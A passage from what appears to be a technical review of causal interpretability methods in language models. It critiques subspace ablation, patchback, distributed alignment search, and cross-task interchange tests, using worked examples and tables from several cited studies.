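When the model wrote its own answers, accuracy fell partly because it often failed to finish them. Removing the subspace reduced the share of outputs that ended properly from 91 to 45 percent and lengthened the average output from 92 to 144 tokens. Constraining the format of the final answer raised accuracy only from 15.1 to 16.4 percent, compared with 27.4 percent without ablation. On GSM8K, removing the subspace in any one third of the generated tokens also lowered accuracy. Shao and colleagues measured 25.0 percent without ablation, 14.1 percent when they removed the subspace only in the first third, 6.2 percent for the middle third and 12.5 percent for the last.

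In a test with a fixed subspace, removing it lowered accuracy by 11.7 points when the options were single letters, 10.9 when they read "Option A" and so on, and 7.8 when the scoring used each option's full text. About a third of the effect may therefore depend on the short labels, but the subspace isn't simply where the model chooses an answer letter. The main result also holds in a larger model, Llama-2-70B, where removing the subspace lowered average accuracy on four tasks from 77.0 to 42.2 percent. Accuracy was 75.8 percent when prompt-estimated directions were removed instead, and 76.2 percent when random ones were.

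### Restoring what the ablation removed

Shao and colleagues then took the questions the model had answered correctly before the ablation but wrongly after it. In the ablated run, they put back the component recorded in the normal run and counted how many correct answers returned. They call this "patchback". The table gives the rates for multiple-choice tasks at layer 10.

| Part restored | Llama-2-7B | Falcon-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
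|---|---|---|---|
| Shared subspace, every step | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shared subspace, one step | 85.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Random subspace | 5.3% | 1.0% | 49.8% |
| Part outside the shared subspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The design guarantees the result in the top row. An ablation after layer 10 affects only later layers, and forced-choice scoring feeds the model the tokens of each option, so it can't generate different text. The activation just before the ablation is therefore the normal h at every step. The ablation turns h into h − UUᵀh, and the restoration adds UUᵀh back. Later layers then receive the same activations as in the normal run, so all the original answers return. This would happen with any subspace, including a random one whose removal had flipped some answers.

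The 0 percent in the bottom row also follows from the design. The ablation never changed the part outside the subspace, so replacing that part with the recording changes nothing and all the answers stay wrong. The result only confirms that the code works as intended, although Shao and colleagues describe it as strong evidence of specificity.

Restoring a single step is more informative because it can fail. In Llama-2-7B, it rescued 84.2 percent of the lost answers at layer 4, 85.7 percent at layer 10 and 65.0 percent at layer 24. In the other two models, it rescued all of them at every layer tested. This full recovery may have the same cause as the result in the top row, because if the score depends on only one token, restoring that token's step restores everything that affects the score.

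The chance level for rescue is above zero because, with only a few options per question, an arbitrary disturbance sometimes restores the correct answer by luck. This may partly explain why random subspaces rescued about half of the lost answers in Qwen2.5-7B.

A donor from another input avoids the problem of simply undoing the ablation. Shao and colleagues tried this on AQuA, the algebra problems mentioned earlier, which have five options:

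| Model and layer | Component from the same question | Component from another question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, layer 10 | 75.1% | 78.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 10 | 100% | 96.1% |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 24 | 57.6% | 36.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 24 | 100% | 24.6% |

At layer 10, another question's component worked about as well as the original, so the component probably doesn't carry a particular answer. When the model wrote its own answer, a component from a different step of the same run also worked nearly as well as the one from the right step (36.0 versus 38.4 percent at layer 10 of Llama-2-7B). Much of what the model needs from this subspace at layer 10 therefore seems to be the same across questions and steps.

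The results at layer 24 suggest that the subspace carries the answer letter by this stage. If the donors' correct letters are evenly spread over the five options, a donor's letter will also be correct for the question being tested about 20 percent of the time. The 24.6 percent for Qwen2.5-7B is close to that. Shao and colleagues report only how often the correct answer returned. Counting how often the model gave the donor's letter would test this idea directly.

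If the useful part at layer 10 is the same on every input, the natural choice is to set the subspace coordinates to their mean, Uᵀμ, instead of zero. This would preserve their average level and remove only their variation across inputs. Shao and colleagues don't report this test. They subtract each task's mean before looking for shared directions, but their ablation removes the whole component of the original activation along those directions, including the mean.

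Mean ablation, the missing test, could change the interpretation of the drop in accuracy from 44.1 to 28.5 percent. If accuracy stayed near 44 percent under mean ablation, the model would need only a constant, much as it does with massive activations. If accuracy still fell to about 28 percent, the variation would matter, and the donors' success would need another explanation. For example, the model might need the component to lie in its normal range, and the mean might fall outside that range, just as the mean of points on a circle lies at the center and not on the circle.

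The tokens that the shared directions favor also fit a general role in producing answers. Shao and colleagues measured how strongly the directions align with the output vectors for several families of tokens in Llama-2-7B:

| Token family | Shared directions | Other directions |
|---|---|---|
| Newlines | 0.374 | 0.204 |
| Digits | 0.314 | 0.261 |
| Phrases that frame an answer | 0.283 | 0.213 |
| Words marking confidence | 0.234 | 0.195 |
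| Words expressing sentiment | 0.171 | 0.176 |

Newlines show by far the largest difference, and a sentiment vocabulary shows none. But these scores come from layer 28, and the main ablations were at layer 10. The scores describe a later subspace, so they can't show what the model lost in those ablations.

### TriForm's ten dimensions

Yuan and Su computed a subspace for reasoning concepts from averages over six surface forms, then tested it by interchange. They took the last-token activation from a prompt in one form, such as English, and patched its component in the subspace into a run on the same concept in another form, such as mathematical notation. The score is the share of the ten most probable next tokens that stayed in the top ten after the patch, and the ranges are over five models.

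| Part replaced | Top-ten tokens preserved |
|---|---|
| 10 random dimensions | about 99% |
| 10 concept dimensions | 90–96% |
| 10 leading principal components | 60–74% |
| Whole activation | 44–56% |

Yuan and Su's score measures how little an intervention changes the output, so an intervention that did nothing would score 100 percent. Random directions score highest in the table because replacing them does almost nothing. A high score is therefore not evidence of shared reasoning, and it doesn't support Yuan and Su's conclusion that the ten concept dimensions are "causally sufficient for cross-form reasoning".

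The choice of donors makes this problem worse. Because both prompts express the same concept, the output would stay the same whether the subspace carried the concept perfectly or had no effect, so the test can't distinguish these cases. The sample prompts also state their conclusion, as in "Therefore the ground is wet," so the model has no reasoning left to do at the point of the patch. Its next tokens may depend mostly on how a text in that form continues.

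The size of the change each patch makes to the activation could fully explain the order of the four rows. The change is UUᵀ(h′ − h). For ten random dimensions, its squared length is on average 10/d of the squared length of h′ − h, or 0.2 to 0.6 percent in these models. The leading principal components mostly reflect form, which differs between the two prompts, so replacing them makes a large change. Averaging over forms suppresses form in the concept dimensions, and the two prompts have the same concept, so their components should differ little there. A control with equal energy would replace h with h + v, where v has a random direction and the same length as the change from the concept patch. If that also preserved 90 to 96 percent of the tokens, the concept subspace would have no special role in the result.

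The reported uncertainty is also unreliable. In all five models, the main figure for the concept dimensions lies above its 95 percent confidence interval. For GPT-2 XL, the figure is 90.4 percent and the interval is 82 to 89 percent. Errors of this size wouldn't change the order of the rows, but they make the exact percentages doubtful.

A better test would stop each prompt before its conclusion and use a donor whose concept or numbers differ from the recipient's. For example, the recipient could be an English problem whose answer is 6, and the donor a Python problem whose answer is 9. If replacing the recipient's subspace component with the donor's made the model answer 9 in English, the subspace would have carried content across forms. The score should count answers that match the donor's, and whole-state patching should score high before anyone interprets the subspace result.

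Yuan and Su's ablations show that the subspace has some effect. Setting the ten concept dimensions to zero changed the next-token probabilities by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.05 to 0.43. Removing only five dimensions that distinguish the forms had a larger effect in every model, with divergences of 0.70 to 2.02. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was about twenty times as large.

However, the divergence increases with any change in the output, not only a loss of reasoning. The formula also sets the subspace to zero, so some of the effect may come from removing the concept dimensions' average value. Yuan and Su report no ablation of ten random dimensions or ten leading principal components. Without those controls, the divergences can't show that the model depends more on the concept subspace than on any other ten dimensions.

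## When a subspace intervention overstates what the network does

Even when an interchange changes the model's answer to the donor's and outperforms controls of equal rank and energy, it may work through a route the model doesn't use on ordinary inputs. This risk is greatest when researchers train the subspace on the model's output. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the best-known method of this kind, starts from a random subspace, interchanges activations along it for many pairs of prompts, and adjusts the subspace until the model gives the answer that fits the donor.

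### A dormant pathway in three units

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use a network with three hidden units to illustrate the problem. On input x, the units take the values (x, 0, x). The output is the third unit plus twice the second, so it equals x. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is connected to the output but dormant, because it is always 0. The input therefore affects the output only through the third unit.

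Suppose the network runs on the input 1 and the donor run has the input 5:

| Part taken from the donor | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Everything outside that direction | (3, −2, 5) | 1 |
| Whole activation | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines unit 1, which is disconnected, with unit 2, which is dormant. The two runs differ along this direction only because unit 1 differs, but moving the activation along it raises both units by 2. Unit 2 then takes a value that no input produces and adds 4 to the output.

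Comparing the subspace with its complement doesn't expose this, because interchanging the complement leaves the output at 1, just as it does for unit 3. Interchanging the whole activation doesn't help either, because it also changes the output to 5.

### The same pattern in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. After "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model should answer "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this record to pick the other name. It found no significant role for the layer 8 MLP, the part of the layer that processes each token separately. In GPT-2 small, an MLP computes 3,072 values, which a matrix compresses to 768, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the MLP's output.

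They trained one direction with DAS on the MLP's 3,072 values and another on the residual stream after layer 8. They tested both directions on new names and a new template, using donors in which the two names came in the opposite order. The table shows how much each interchange reduced the model's preference for the correct name over the repeated one, measured as a difference in token scores. A reduction above 100 percent means that the model prefers the repeated name on average.

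| Part taken from the donor | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Its disconnected part | 0% | 13.9% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The learned MLP direction removed almost half of the preference, whereas interchanging the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened it. Most of the direction's effect also disappeared without its disconnected part. The residual-stream direction lost little in the same test. (In the residual stream, "connected" means the 192 dimensions that three of the later heads read, which is only an approximation.)

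A higher rank didn't solve the problem. With 100 dimensions, the MLP score was 62 percent, but it fell to 17 percent when the connected and disconnected parts could no longer act together.

These comparisons are central to the checks that Makelov and colleagues propose. A researcher runs one interchange on the connected part alone and another on the whole component, and measures which part of the direction varies more between prompts. Makelov and colleagues also recommend working in the residual stream and identifying which components write to the direction. In GPT-2, output along the residual-stream direction depended on name order only for the heads already known to record that order.

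### Whether the effect is an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations ordinarily vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a good direction can have a disconnected part too. To show this, they apply the check to unit 3 of the small network. Its connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and this part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would reject the unit that carries the signal.

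That calculation leaves the connected part at its original length of 0.45, although an interchange requires a unit vector. At unit length, the output is 5 and unit 3 passes, so the counterexample fails. Rescaling removes the loss, whereas Wu and colleagues expect it to make the loss larger. But the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes, because its connected part lies along the same line, so the check doesn't distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that rotating the axes of the hidden layer makes the two directions swap roles. The check is more informative in a real MLP, where the connected part has 768 dimensions and needn't point in the direction that changes the answer.

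The reply also calls the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the learned MLP direction made the model give the wrong name in only 4.2 percent of cases, compared with about 85 percent in earlier DAS work by Wu and colleagues. But several components supply the name-order signal, so a single one can matter without flipping the answer. Makelov and colleagues found stronger cases in GPT-2 XL, where directions in single MLP layers often changed a recalled fact, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. Neither the connected part nor the whole MLP activation had this effect.

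Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case as "evidence of latent causal structure". This is reasonable if the question is what a network can be made to do, but a compact shared variable has to carry the answer in normal runs. The strongest evidence on this point comes from Makelov and colleagues, who trained a direction on an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. The effect was even larger than before, so it depends on the MLP's position in the network and hardly at all on what the MLP has learned.

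Geiger, a co-author of the reply, also joined the original paper as a co-author for its conference version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). That version still uses the word "illusion" and suggests that the effect is strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset.

### How a part can exceed the whole

The learned direction in GPT-2's residual stream had a larger effect than the whole residual stream, 140.7 against 123.6 percent. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen. Let Δ = h′ − h be the difference between the donor's activation and the original, and let the gradient γ give the rate at which the output changes with each coordinate. The output here is the log odds of the donor's answer over the original answer. To first order, which means treating the output as linear in the activation, the effects are:

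- whole activation: γᵀΔ
- subspace: γᵀUUᵀΔ
- complement: γᵀ(I − UUᵀ)Δ

The effects of intervening on the subspace and on its complement add up to the effect of intervening on the whole activation. The subspace therefore has a larger effect than the whole activation exactly when intervening on the complement moves the output back toward the original answer.

For Δ = (1, 1) and γ = (2, −1), a unit direction u has effect (γᵀu)(uᵀΔ). The largest effect of any direction is ½(γᵀΔ + ‖γ‖‖Δ‖) = ½(1 + √10).

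| Part taken from the donor | Change in the activation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | (1, 1) | 1 |
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | 2 |
| Second coordinate | (0, 1) | −1 |
| Best direction, about (0.99, 0.16) | (1.13, 0.18) | 2.08 |
| Direction perpendicular to it | (−0.13, 0.82) | −1.08 |

The best direction does better for two reasons. It omits most of the change in the second coordinate, which opposes the donor's answer, and it moves the first coordinate 13 percent further than the donor's value. The gain from the omission may reflect two real signals in the network that partly cancel, but the gain from moving further exists only because of the intervention.

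A dormant pathway is the extreme case. With Δ = (1, 0) and γ = (0, 1), the first coordinate varies but doesn't affect the output, and the second affects the output but doesn't vary. Intervening on the whole activation has no effect, but intervening only along the diagonal direction has an effect of ½.

This also affects B(k), the share of behavior recovered. In the first example, B is 208 percent at rank 1 and 100 percent at rank 2, so a researcher who looked only at rank 1 might conclude that one dimension carries the whole variable.

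How much an intervention on one direction can exceed the effect of intervening on the whole activation depends on the angle θ between γ and Δ. If all pairs of prompts share the same γ, intervening on the direction with the largest effect has ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of intervening on the whole activation. In tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees in the final layer, which gives a factor of about 3.3.

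### How much the training objective matters

DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which approaches zero only as the probability of the donor's answer approaches 1. The donor run itself rarely reaches that probability, so the loss keeps falling as the effect grows, even after the interchange matches the donor run.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in fourteen models, using the final layer's activation at the last token. Copying that whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole prompt, so the correct reference is known. They considered 1,124 combinations of task and model in which some direction could exceed the reference. DAS with cross-entropy exceeded it in 1,096 of them, with a median effect of 1.64 to 3.00 times the reference, depending on the model. When they started from the same random directions and changed only the loss, to the squared distance from the reference,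 the median result was within 3.0 percent of the reference.

The excess could still come from a real second signal. In the benchmark CausalGym, for example, the prompts for subject–verb agreement change the noun along with its number, and the change of noun might counteract the effect of the change in number on the answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz made pairs that change only the number, and DAS exceeded the reference in all 84 combinations of task and model. So the change of noun probably doesn't explain the excess, though these pairs can't separate number from other features of the plural form.

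DAS still exceeded the reference in 223 of 224 cases when tested on new prompts about facts such as a city's language. The excess often disappeared when the test prompts had a different template or grammatical construction, so testing on a held-out task is worthwhile but not sufficient.

Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with whole-state patching in earlier layers of six small models, at 18,221 combinations of task, layer and text region. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300, DAS had an effect even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even when another region was patched too. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median 4 percent as large as the effect of replacing the whole prompt. All these tests used the residual stream, so intervening there doesn't prevent inflated effects.

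Much of the DAS direction's extra effect came from changes in attention. In one movie review, copying the whole activation at a verb in layer 10 moved the answer about 10 percent as far as replacing the prompt did, while intervening on the DAS direction moved it 86 percent as far. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held the later attention weights at their original values, the DAS effect fell to 9 percent. The learned direction had worked mostly by making the last token attend more to that verb.

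The choice of target matters in these layers too. Training with squared error still produced an excess when the target was the effect of replacing the whole prompt, because one position normally produces only part of that effect. Most of the excess disappeared when the target was the effect of patching the whole state at the same position. But matching that effect is weak evidence about the direction, because the direction was trained to match it.

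### Two published results

CausalGym ranks methods for locating grammatical features on 29 tasks. DAS scores highest, at a median of 2.1 to 3.1 times the score of whole-state patching, depending on model size. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code swaps two token positions, which affects 19 of the tasks. On the ten unaffected tasks, DAS beat whole-state patching in all 90 combinations of task and model size, while the other methods did so in 76 of 600. With the code fixed, DAS still led on the 19 affected tasks at all five model sizes they re-ran.

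The benchmark also reports selectivity, a method's score minus its score on a control task with arbitrary labels. By this measure, DAS beat whole-state patching on the median task in only the two smallest of nine models. Its higher raw scores therefore aren't good evidence that it locates the features better.

The second result is from Tigges and colleagues (2024), who reported a score of 109.8 percent for a direction for positive or negative sentiment in Pythia-1.4b. Their code swaps the activation's component along this direction at every position of a layer. Copying the whole activation at those positions scores exactly 100 percent. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment and got 114.7 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 85.0 to 137.4. That interval includes 100, so the direction isn't reliably better than the whole activation. The training objective also explains less here, because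 the code trains the direction at a single adjective but applies it at every position.

### Flexible maps and unnatural activations

DAS is restricted to linear subspaces, but a more flexible method can learn any function that translates activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm. Tanyel and Ayvaz report that Sutter and colleagues (2025) found such a match meaningless if the function is unrestricted, because the function can learn the task itself. Sutter and colleagues saw signs of this even with linear maps, which sometimes produced the expected answer more often than the network answered correctly. If a model is right on 80 percent of donor prompts but interchanges produce the expected answer 90 percent of the time, the map has contributed something the donor runs lacked.

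Interventions can also create activations that no prompt produces. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, Grant and colleagues (2026) distinguish harmless cases, which don't affect behavior, from harmful ones, which activate hidden pathways. The GPT-2 case looks harmful. The MLP's output normally depends only weakly on the order of the names, but Makelov and colleagues found that after the interchange it depended strongly on the order, in the opposite direction.

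The length of a patched activation doesn't reliably show whether the patch has made it abnormal. In the three-unit network, the patched activation (3, 2, 1) has a length of 3.7, which is between 1.4 for the original and 7.1 for the donor. A better check is to compare each coordinate with its usual spread. Unit 2 is always 0 in normal runs, so a value of 2 stands out. In a language model, the researcher can make the same comparison along the principal components of ordinary activations, including those with little variance.

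Whole-state patching isn't fully natural either, because it puts an activation from one run into the context of another. In Pythia-410m, patching whole activations at the adjective and verb had up to 121.7 percent of the effect of replacing the prompt. The baseline for a subspace patch is therefore whole-state patching at the same positions, even where its effect exceeds 100 percent.

### A check for subspaces fitted across tasks

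Training on several tasks can go wrong in another way. Suppose two tasks share the output gradient (0, 0, 1), perhaps because both end in "yes" or "no". The donor changes the activation in perpendicular directions, by (1, 0, 0) in one task and (0, 1, 0) in the other, so copying the whole activation does nothing in either task. But copying only the component along (0.5, 0.5, 0.71) has an effect of 0.35 in both, and training for the largest average effect would choose that direction.

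Testing on a third task exposes this if that task varies along yet another direction. It doesn't if all the tasks carry the same disconnected trace, such as a record of a template word. Whole-state patching on the held-out task catches that case, because its effect there is zero. The check therefore combines several measurements:

1. Fit the subspace without the held-out task. On that task, use pairs with different correct answers and measure the change in log odds. Accuracy can hide an excess once whole-state patching gets every pair right.

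2. Copy the whole activation at the same layer and positions. Repeat this together with one other position, in case the network needs both to produce the effect.

3. Interchange the complement. If the effects of the subspace and the complement don't add up to roughly the whole, the first-order explanation doesn't apply.

4. Repeat the interchange with a subspace chosen without seeing the output, such as the difference between the average activations for two values of the variable. Fit it on the same training tasks.

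5. Repeat the interchange of the trained subspace with the later attention weights held fixed.

Step 4 works because the difference of averages isn't optimized to have a larger effect than patching the whole activation. If the variable always changes the activation along one line, patching along the difference of averages has the same first-order effect as patching the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that, summed over positions and layers, the difference of averages had 0.88 times the effect of patching the whole activation, and the gradient direction had 0.93 times. The direction halfway between the two had 2.11 times the effect, although no training was involved.

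The following made-up results, as percentages of the effect of replacing the whole prompt, show how to read the measurements:

| Whole activation | Trained subspace | Complement | Difference of averages | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 76 | 4 | 72 | The subspace accounts for nearly all of the effect at this site |
| 80 | 170 | −90 | 75 | The site matters, but the excess of 90 isn't evidence for the subspace |
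| 1 | 40 | −39 | 2 | There is no evidence that the network uses this site |
| 80 | 15 | 65 | 12 | The held-out task depends mostly on other directions |

An excess doesn't prove that a direction is wrong. Makelov and colleagues have good evidence for their residual-stream direction, even though its effect exceeds that of the whole activation. A wrong direction can also show no excess. For example, the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 in the three-unit network would produce a result like the top row. When the subspace lies inside an MLP, the researcher should therefore also test its connected part separately.

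## Testing whether the subspace carries the same variable in every task

A compact shared variable has to determine the answer in the same way in every task. The most direct test takes a subspace from one task and uses it, unchanged, to control the answers in another:

1. Fit the subspace on task A and freeze it.

2. Pick pairs of inputs from task B that have different values of the variable.

3. Copy the donor's component in the subspace into the recipient's run.

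4. Count how often the model gives the answer that the donor's value predicts for the recipient.

5. Repeat with a subspace fitted on task B itself, with the whole activation, and with random subspaces of the same rank.

In step 4, the predicted answer often differs from the donor's own answer. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers. In one example, the donor prompt contains 60 and 10, and the recipient prompt contains 3 and 10. After patching, the model answers 3, as we would expect if the activation encodes which position holds the larger number. If the activation carried the maximum value instead, the model would answer 60. A score that counted only copies of the donor's answer would miss the patch's effect.

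The donor can also come from task A, which makes the test stricter. Suppose a direction represents large numbers as +1 and small ones as −1 in task A, but the signs are reversed in task B. Interchanges between two inputs of task B work because the donor and recipient use the same signs. But a donor from task A with a large number makes the model treat the number in task B as small. Success with donors from task B therefore shows that the tasks use the same directions, and success with donors from task A also shows that a given value has the same coordinates in both tasks.

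### What other kinds of transfer leave open

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks' subspaces overlap | Activations vary along common directions | The directions may carry different variables |
| A classifier trained on task A works on task B | Both tasks' activations contain the information in a similar form | Later layers may ignore it |
| Ablating the subspace harms both tasks equally | Both tasks need something in the subspace | It may be general machinery |
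| Interchange works with donors from task B | The tasks use the same directions to decide the answer | A value may have different coordinates in each task |
| Interchange works with donors from task A | A value has the same coordinates in both tasks | The value may just be the answer word |

Shalev Merin's digit classifier is an example of the second row because it also recognized digits that hardly affected the answer. Shao and colleagues' ablation is an example of the third because activations recorded on a different question could repair the damage it caused.

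The bottom row matters most in late layers, where the activation already resembles the output. Two tasks that can both have the answer "Paris" probably share a late representation of that word, even if the model reached that answer in unrelated ways. To rule out this explanation, the researcher needs donors for which the variable and the donor's answer predict different outputs, as in the example with 3 and 60.

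### Factual relations as tasks

Tang and colleagues studied 34 factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. They used prompts with twelve worked examples and tested 90 held-out queries per relation. At layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, they kept the directions along which activations varied most closely with the output vector for the correct answer's first token. This gave the subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions mentioned earlier. The table shows the accuracies behind its 78.8 percent recovery in runs with corrupted examples:

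| Part copied from the clean run | Accuracy | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.0% | 0% |
| Complement (4,023 dimensions) | 40.0% | 0% |
| Learned subspace (73 dimensions) | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| Whole activation | 65.5% | 98.1% |

In a second test, the donor run applied a different relation from the recipient run. Copying the learned subspace redirected 58.8 percent of answers to the donor's relation, compared with 2.5 percent without intervention and 2.3 percent with a random subspace. In Qwen2.5-7B, copying a 45-dimensional subspace redirected 59 percent of answers in one direction and 56 percent in the other, close to the 69 and 61 percent from copying the whole activation.

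These interchange effects are real, but the relations probably don't count as different tasks. In each one, the model recalls a fact about an entity and gives it in the same format. The relations may be better regarded as 34 values of one variable, "which relation to apply", within a single task. Tang and colleagues also fitted the subspace on all 34 relations together and held out only queries, so the main results don't show that the subspace works for a relation left out of the fitting. Transfer failed in their closest test of it, a control in which a subspace of the same rank from an unrelated task redirected only 3.3 percent of answers.

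The subspace may also carry the answer instead of the relation, and the test can't distinguish the two because the donor and recipient prompts concern the same entity. Suppose the recipient prompt is about France's capital and the donor prompt is about its language. The patched model should output "French" whether the subspace carries the relation "language" or the answer "French". With a donor prompt about Japan's language, the patched model should output "French" if the subspace carries the relation and "Japanese" if it carries the answer.

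The subspace's size suggests that it contains more than the relation. A variable with one fixed value for each of 34 relations needs at most 33 dimensions. The estimated rank fell as Tang and colleagues used more data, but it leveled off at about 61. The extra dimensions could contain differences between answers within a relation, which the estimator favors because it selects variation that follows the answer's output vector.

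The complement also contains information about the task, so the 0 percent in the table doesn't mean that the subspace contains all of it. In a related experiment, Tang and colleagues took the change that the worked examples made to the activation and added parts of it to a run without examples. With twelve examples, adding the part in the learned subspace gave an accuracy of about 66 percent, and adding the part in the complement gave 58 percent.

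### A router for beliefs, paintings and the past

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* comes closer to testing transfer between tasks. Its prompts give an object one color in reality and another in an alternative situation, as in "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." The alternative situations include paintings, beliefs, dreams, the past and hypotheticals. The study looks for a "router", a subspace that determines which situation's color the model reports.

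It first computes a direction for each of ten types of situation by comparing activations for the alternative with those for reality. These directions have an effective rank of about 4 to 5, and one component accounts for about 40 percent of their variance. In Qwen2.5-3B and Pythia-2.8b, the average cosine between two types is 0.29 to 0.33. If ten directions of equal length had those cosines, a common component would account for 36 to 40 percent of their squared length. If the rest were spread evenly over the other nine dimensions, the effective rank would be about 5. The geometry is therefore consistent with one shared direction plus a part specific to each type, with the specific parts larger in total.

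Some of these specific parts are shared by a class of situations. A classifier that distinguishes the alternative from reality transfers better between related types, such as beliefs and reported speech (0.89 to 0.92), than between types from different classes (0.53 to 0.76).

The causal results show more sharing than the geometry does. The study used DAS to train a rank-8 subspace on one type, such as hypotheticals, and applied it unchanged to others, such as beliefs and the past. To adjust for chance, it calculated a transfer index from the rate at which the answer changed as predicted: (cross-type rate − random rate) / (own-type rate − random rate). For example, if the rate is 83 percent on other types, 100 percent on the subspace's own type and 37 percent with a random subspace, the index is 46/63, or 0.73.

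| Model | Own type | Other types | Transfer index (range over three runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100% | 81–85% | 0.73 (0.67–0.78) |
| Pythia-2.8b | 100% | 92% | 0.89 (0.88–0.89) |
| Falcon3-3B | 100% | 79–84% | 0.71 (0.66–0.74) |

A subspace trained on the past also controlled answers about the future in 81 to 90 percent of cases, although the original types didn't include the future. A rank of 4 worked about as well as a rank of 8.

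The threshold for a shared mechanism, set in advance, was an index of 0.7. All three averages reach it, but in Qwen and Falcon3 the range over runs extends below it. The index also depends on the random baseline, which was 28 to 38 percent here. In an earlier experiment with paintings, a single random direction changed 58 percent of answers in Qwen and 70 percent in Falcon3, apparently because the donor's color leaked into the recipient. Those baselines would lower the indices to about 0.6 and 0.4. The table's baseline is the better choice because it has the same rank as the trained subspace, but a slightly higher baseline could put an index just above 0.7 below the threshold.

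The color leakage suggests that the transfer could also come from copying the answer color. Every prompt has one of four colors as its answer, so a rank-4 subspace could contain all the differences between the average activations for the answers, as with the answer letters A to D. In Qwen, the intervention is also close to the output, at layer 34 of 36. If the donor and recipient have the same alternative color, copying the color would look the same as selecting the right situation.

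The study addresses this with donors whose color differs from the recipient's. After the interchange, Qwen usually output the recipient's own painting color, and it output the donor's color at most 13 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the subspace selects a situation, but the control used paintings. Repeating it with a subspace trained on hypotheticals and applied to beliefs would greatly strengthen the evidence for a common router. A color representation near the output is a less likely explanation in Pythia and Falcon3, because the interventions were just past the middle of the network.

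### Reading one-way transfer

Sometimes a subspace from task A works in task B but not the other way around. When we test task A's subspace in task B, the basis U in the previous section's first-order formula, γᵀUUᵀΔ, comes from task A, but the difference Δ and the gradient γ come from task B. The result depends on what varies in task B and what the model's later layers use there, so the two directions can give different results.

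The simplest reason for one-way transfer is that one task uses everything the other uses and more. Suppose task A uses only the first coordinate, with Δ = γ = (1, 0), and task B uses both, with Δ = γ = (1, 1). Task A's subspace is a line and produces half the full effect in task B. Task B's subspace is the plane of both coordinates and produces the full effect in task A. The asymmetry then correctly indicates that the tasks share the first coordinate and that only task B uses the second.

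Redundancy can produce the same pattern. Suppose changing either coordinate is enough to change the answer in task A, but task B uses only the second. DAS may find only the first coordinate in task A, because nothing in training requires the second. That subspace fails in task B, whereas task B's subspace works in task A. Task A also uses everything that task B uses, so the failure arises only because training happened to select the first coordinate. Refitting task A's subspace from several random starts, or with the first coordinate held fixed, can reveal that the second also works.

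*One mechanism for many mental spaces* gives an example of how fragile an asymmetry can be. It trained separate subspaces for values that the prompt states and values that the model has to infer. The table shows the fraction of a subspace's effect on its own kind of value that carried over to the other kind in Qwen2.5-14B:

| Type of situation | Stated to inferred | Inferred to stated |
|---|---|---|
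| Belief | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Counterfactual | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| Painting | 0.64 | 0.51 |

The counterfactual row looks like the nested case, where inferring a value uses everything that storing a stated value uses, plus something else. But in Mistral-Small-24B, transfer for counterfactuals was about equal in both directions, so the study draws no conclusion from the asymmetry and claims only that the two kinds of value share a few directions. The asymmetry for paintings is more consistent. In all three smaller models, routers trained on paintings transferred less well to other types than routers trained on nonfictional ones. This could mean that paintings have more structure of their own, or that DAS has more ways to solve the painting task.

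### Aligning two contexts with a rotation

If two tasks arrange the same values in the same pattern but along different directions, a frozen subspace fails. A researcher can instead fit a subspace in each task and learn a map between them. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for different contexts within a task, where each context was a different set of worked examples. They gave Llama-3.1 70B a definition, such as "dried grape", and asked for the word, in this case "raisin".

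For each context, they used generalized canonical correlation to find a subspace that persists across the middle and late layers. They then learned an orthogonal map Q, which is a rotation that may include a reflection, from one context's coordinates to the other's. They fitted Q on some concepts and tested it on others. To change "raisin" into "moon" in the target context, they took the difference between the two activations in the source context, mapped it, and added it to the target run on "raisin":

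h ← h + VQWᵀ(h_moon − h_raisin),

where the columns of W and V span the source and target subspaces. The score is how much the log odds of "moon" over "raisin" increase. It peaked at 17.1 around layer 44, close to the score for an interchange within one context and far above the one for random subspaces.

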